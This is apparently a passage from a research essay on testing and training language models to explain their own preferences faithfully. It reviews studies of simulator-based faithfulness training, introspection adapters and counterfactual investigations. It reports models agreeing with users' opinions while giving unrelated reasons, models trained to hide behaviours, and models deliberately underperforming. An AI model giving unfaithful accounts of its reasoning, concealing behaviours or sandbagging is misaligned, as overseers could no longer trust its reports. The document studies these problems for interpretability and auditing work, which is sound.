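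A condition without any choices helps show how much the choices reveal, but it isn't essential. A simulator that sees the choices also has its general knowledge, so an explanation that improves on the first row also improves on general knowledge alone.

The last row is the hardest to get right, because its result depends on which model writes the description. The base model is a good choice because it lacks only the edit, although the edit may also have made the edited model a worse writer. A stronger model's description would be harder to beat. In either case, the edited model should see the same choices when it explains itself, so that the outside writer has no extra evidence.

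Suppose the simulator predicts 80% of new choices from the observed choices alone, 86% with the outside description and 88% with the self-explanation. The self-explanation adds eight points, but an outsider could have supplied six of them. Only the remaining two points suggest that the model had information about its preferences that the observed choices did not show.

If the two descriptions lead to different results on one pair in ten, a tester needs about 1,000 pairs before a difference of two percentage points is clearly larger than chance. The 200 pairs are enough to show that an explanation helps, but too few to show that it had to come from the model itself.

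## Whether explanations remain evidence after training to explain

These comparisons assume that nobody has trained the edited model to do well in them. A developer who wants useful explanations could do so by rewarding the model whenever a simulator that has read its reasons predicts its choices correctly. The score would probably rise, but the views differ on what that would show. If an explanation is faithful to the extent that it improves predictions, this training makes explanations more faithful. A sceptic would reply that the model may only have learned which sentences influence that simulator's predictions, or may have started making more predictable choices.

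Plunkett and colleagues avoided part of the problem by training their models on correct attribute weights, but that works only when the developer already knows the weights. After most edits, the training has to rely on the model's observed choices.

### Rewarding reasoning that helps a simulator

Hase and Potts call their method Counterfactual Simulation Training. It works on the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The method has five steps, and each round of training repeats the last four:

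1. Make pairs of questions. In one version, the original question contains a planted hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion about the answer, and the new question is the same without the hint. In the other version, a language model writes a related question, for instance by asking for the least instead of the most.
2. Record the model's answers to both questions and its reasoning on the original.
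3. Show a simulator the original question, reasoning and answer, and have it predict the answer to the new question. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. Have an untrained copy of the model rewrite unfaithful reasoning, in up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model to make the faithful reasoning more probable and the unfaithful reasoning less probable. An example gets extra weight if the reasoning turned a wrong prediction into a right one, or the reverse.

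A user asked whether a woman had done wrong by eating her husband's donut, and added that they thought she had not. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b agreed, although it gave the opposite answer when the user stated no opinion. Before training, its reasoning presented the answer as a moral judgement about a minor offence. After training, the model reasoned that she had done wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and again answered that she had not. A simulator could now predict how the model would answer if the user stated no opinion.

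With planted hints, training raised the G-mean by about 35 points on a set of exam questions and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. With ordinary related questions, it raised the simulator's accuracy by only about two points. G-mean and accuracy are different scales, but a large gap remains when both gains are expressed as accuracy. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the share of hint-changed answers that the simulator recognised from 12% to 87%. If hints changed 35% of answers, as they did on the exam questions, that improvement would add about 26 points of accuracy.

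Hase and Potts suggest that a model can't explain the right features if it can't anticipate what will change. When they moved the hint from the explained question to the new one, the model had to guess which hint to discuss, and it guessed at random. The changes are easier to anticipate in a test with flats because the same few features vary every time. But a useful explanation of a choice between flats has to convey how much each feature counts, whereas a hint either changes the answer or doesn't.

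The training also generalised unevenly. It worked on kinds of hint the model had never seen, but a model trained on hints did not improve on ordinary questions. The training worked especially poorly on hints that argued against an answer. After training on four such hints, Qwen3-235B fitted the training examples perfectly, but its G-mean on new questions with the same hints rose only from 53% to 57%.

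### When the choices move instead

The two-point gain on ordinary questions did not always come from better reasoning. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that never saw the reasoning also improved, so the model's answers had become easier to predict. On the other two, the reasoning contributed more after training, but only by 0.9 and 1.5 points.

*Self-CTRL* makes this second route explicit. It rewards agreement between a model's description of its behaviour and the behaviour itself, and can update either one. When it updated the descriptions, a third-party auditor model's score at predicting refusals rose from 36% to 92%. When it updated the behaviour, the failure rate on a safety benchmark fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. That change was welcome because the model's stated rules were better than its behaviour.

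After a preference edit, the same change could undo the edit. Suppose the edited model, with weights of 3 for quiet and 1 for size, explains that it always takes the quieter flat. This is wrong whenever the other flat's lead in size is more than three times the quieter flat's lead in quiet. By the geometry used earlier, the explanation predicts about 90% of the model's choices. Training could raise that to 100% by making the model ignore size. The explanation would then be true, but the model would no longer have the preference the developer gave it.

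Hase and Potts describe a subtler version of this risk. Reasoning can correct a simulator's prediction only if the prediction was wrong without it, which usually means that a hint had changed the model's answer. Giving such examples extra weight therefore also rewards the model for following hints. Hase and Potts set the weight at five because higher values could make the hints more influential.

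The training can also change the model's choices, because the model writes its reasoning before it answers and may then follow that reasoning.

### Explanations that keep up with the model

There is also evidence that training can make explanations more accurate. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change if a cue, such as a hint, were removed. They based the target statements on the model's behaviour before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also changes behaviour, so some of these statements became wrong, and a model that had only learned to imitate them would describe its old behaviour.

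The researchers added a penalty that kept the model's behaviour close to the original, though some drift remained. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time on exam questions with hints, 82% on judgements of people's conduct and 63% on refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

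Guo and colleagues also copied internal activity from one prompt into another. The resulting shifts in answers and explanations had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without it. The answers and explanations of the model trained with the penalty therefore seem to depend on much the same internal activity, as a grounded explanation requires.

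Their most useful result for preference edits is that the model's explanations followed its behaviour even when other training was changing that behaviour at the same time, with no new examples of correct explanations. A developer might therefore train a model to explain itself during a preference edit. But the example explanations have to stay fairly close to the model's current behaviour, so after a drastic edit its explanations could stop matching what it does. The model was also answering a fixed question about a known cue, and free-text reasons may not follow changes in behaviour as well.

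*Self-CTRL* reports a similar success with learned tendencies. The researchers fine-tuned a model to produce flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For 40 of the coins, they then rewarded the model for stating probabilities that fitted its own flips. On ten coins for which the model received neither this reward nor any correct answers, the fit between stated and actual probabilities rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A model trained on the correct answers for the other 90 coins reached 0.62. Like random attribute weights, arbitrary coin biases can't be worked out from general knowledge.

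### Behaviours that nobody planted

In the hint and coin experiments, the researchers chose what caused the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* introduced the CHIVE pipeline (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to study behaviour whose causes are unknown. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour and sets a yes-or-no question for detecting it. It then edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses to each version and measures how often the behaviour occurs. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's conclusion.

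One prompt asked Qwen3-8B to pick two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list, the model picked it in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the show was at the end, the model picked it in four. A reader who trusted the stated reason would have expected the order to make no difference.

The researchers turned each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved the rate by at most 15. They tested whether three tools that turn a model's internal activity into text would help another model judge these claims. An activation oracle answers questions about the activity, a natural-language autoencoder describes it in sentences, and a sparse autoencoder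 lists labelled features. The scores below are for claims about Gemma-3-27B. Each score is the probability of rating a true claim as more likely than a false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
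| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor. Their output usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for three of 479 sampled true claims. They also made Opus predict no effect more often, which lowered its accuracy on true claims and raised it by about as much on false ones.

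Earlier studies found such tools useful on fine-tuned models, where an implanted habit can show up as a concept absent from the prompt. The tools might do better on an edited model, since it is also fine-tuned. But signs of a learned preference may not stand out when the prompt already mentions the same concept, as when a model trained to prefer quiet reads a description of two flats that mentions noise.

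The researchers then used the experiments to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would have changed their own behaviour. Both improved on new investigations, on transcripts from a different source, and on planted hints, which the training had not included. On the new investigations, they did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. The larger model had investigated itself, so its improvement did not depend on a stronger teacher. But in the separate comparison between Qwen and Llama, a model trained on another model's record predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. The training therefore seems to teach accurate facts about a model's behaviour that another model could also learn.

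Training the models to write out the causes in full worked less well. In one test, a user gave an opinion about who was at fault in a dispute, the model agreed, and the researchers asked it why.

| Explainer | Cited the user's opinion when it had changed the answer | Cited it when it had made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 84% | 82% |
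| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 61% | 31% |
| Opus 4.8, reading the transcript | 100% | 100% |

The smaller model had learned to report being influenced whether or not it had been. A copy trained on the yes-or-no questions did far better. When asked whether removing the opinion would change its verdict, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where that was true and 9% of those where it was false. A tester may therefore learn more by asking an edited model whether it would still pick a flat on a busier street than by asking why it picked the flat. The larger model, by contrast, learned to distinguish the cases somewhat in its written explanations but still rarely answered yes to the direct question.

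This helps explain why the trained explanations helped weak simulators and misled strong ones, while untrained explanations helped neither. A strong simulator can already predict much from the transcript, and an explanation that names a specific but wrong cause can lead it to abandon a correct prediction. The models had learned to imitate investigators' reports and had never received a reward from a simulator, so they were not gaming the test. The researchers add that the test may understate what the models learned, because an explanation can be largely right without addressing the particular edit.

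### Adapters that describe a fine-tuned model

Another approach trains a separate component to do the explaining. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nearly 700 models to have known behaviours. One group of 98 was very similar to preference-edited models: each followed a simple rule of choice, such as always buying the cheapest home. The researchers then trained a single adapter that can be added to any of these models to make it describe its own behaviour. A second stage of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

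Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit them. An investigating agent that could use the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. Much simpler adapters also worked to some extent. In a smaller model, an adapter that only added one fixed pattern to the activity in a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. They conclude that the fine-tuned models already contain the information, and that the adapter mostly brings it out.

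However, models with the adapter also report behaviours they don't have. Two of the test models deliberately underperformed on some tasks, and with the adapter they reported something like this in 33.0% of responses. Other misaligned models, which did not underperform, reported it in 15.8%. If one model in twenty underperformed deliberately, only about one such report in ten would come from a model that did. When the researchers applied the adapter to the original model, many of the behaviours it reported came from the adapter's training set.

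The reports also depended on which behaviours were common in the adapter's training. When that training included many models with harmless behaviours, the rate at which the adapter identified misaligned behaviour in the same AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. Similarly, an adapter trained mostly on models that prefer quiet could report that preference in a model that lacks it.

Adapters are weakest on unfamiliar kinds of behaviour. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter to name a topic that a model had learned to bring up after a secret code, and another to summarise news that a model had learned. Each scored above 4 out of 5 on its own task but about 1.2 on the other's, hardly better than asking the model directly. Even an adapter trained to report the secret code failed on all 100 test cases in each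 of five models. Similarly, an adapter might report that a model prefers quiet flats but not when that preference applies.

In both studies, the researchers asked about behaviour they had deliberately implanted, but a developer may worry more about side effects. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 models that other people had fine-tuned. They measured how much each model's compliance with harmful requests had changed from its base model's, and trained adapters to report the change. On new models and new categories of harm, their best adapter averaged 41.3 on a combined score, compared with 33.7 for always giving the most common answer and 36.8 for a simple classifier based on the model's internal activity. The adapter had learned something about unintended changes, but too little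 to make a single report reliable.

### Testing a model that has learned to explain

Training can make a model's explanations more accurate, most clearly when the questions are narrow and the model's behaviour barely changes. The gains are much smaller or less reliable for open-ended reasons and unfamiliar behaviour, which a test of an edited model would involve. A high score from a model trained to explain itself is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from a model without that training, unless the tester takes precautions.

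The tester should use simulators, from weak to strong, that played no part in the training. An improvement that appears only with the training simulator, or only with weak ones, may reflect persuasive wording. The held-out items should also differ in kind from those used to train explanations. A model that learned to explain choices between flats could be tested on choices between refrigerators after a second edit, or on a feature that no training explanation mentioned. Testing only on new pairs of flats would not have exposed the failures that Goel and colleagues found.

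The tester must also record the model's choices again after the explanation training. Suppose the old explanation predicted 180 of the 200 old choices, and the new explanation predicts 190 of the new ones. If the old explanation predicts 188 of the new choices, most of the improvement came from changes in the choices. Comparing the new choices with the old ones will show whether the edited preference has survived.

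A penalty on changes in behaviour reduces this problem. In *Would this change your answer?*, a penalty applied to only 1% of the training examples kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, though it did not improve the model's predictions. The developer can also train a separate adapter for explaining and add it only when the model explains. The explanations then come from a slightly different model, so the tester has to score them against the choices made without the adapter.

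*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for mentioning a factor only if it influenced the decision, which would discourage false reports during training. To detect any that remain, the tester can give the same explanation training to the base model and to models edited in the opposite direction. If those models also report a love of quiet, the edited model's report is no evidence that the edit worked.
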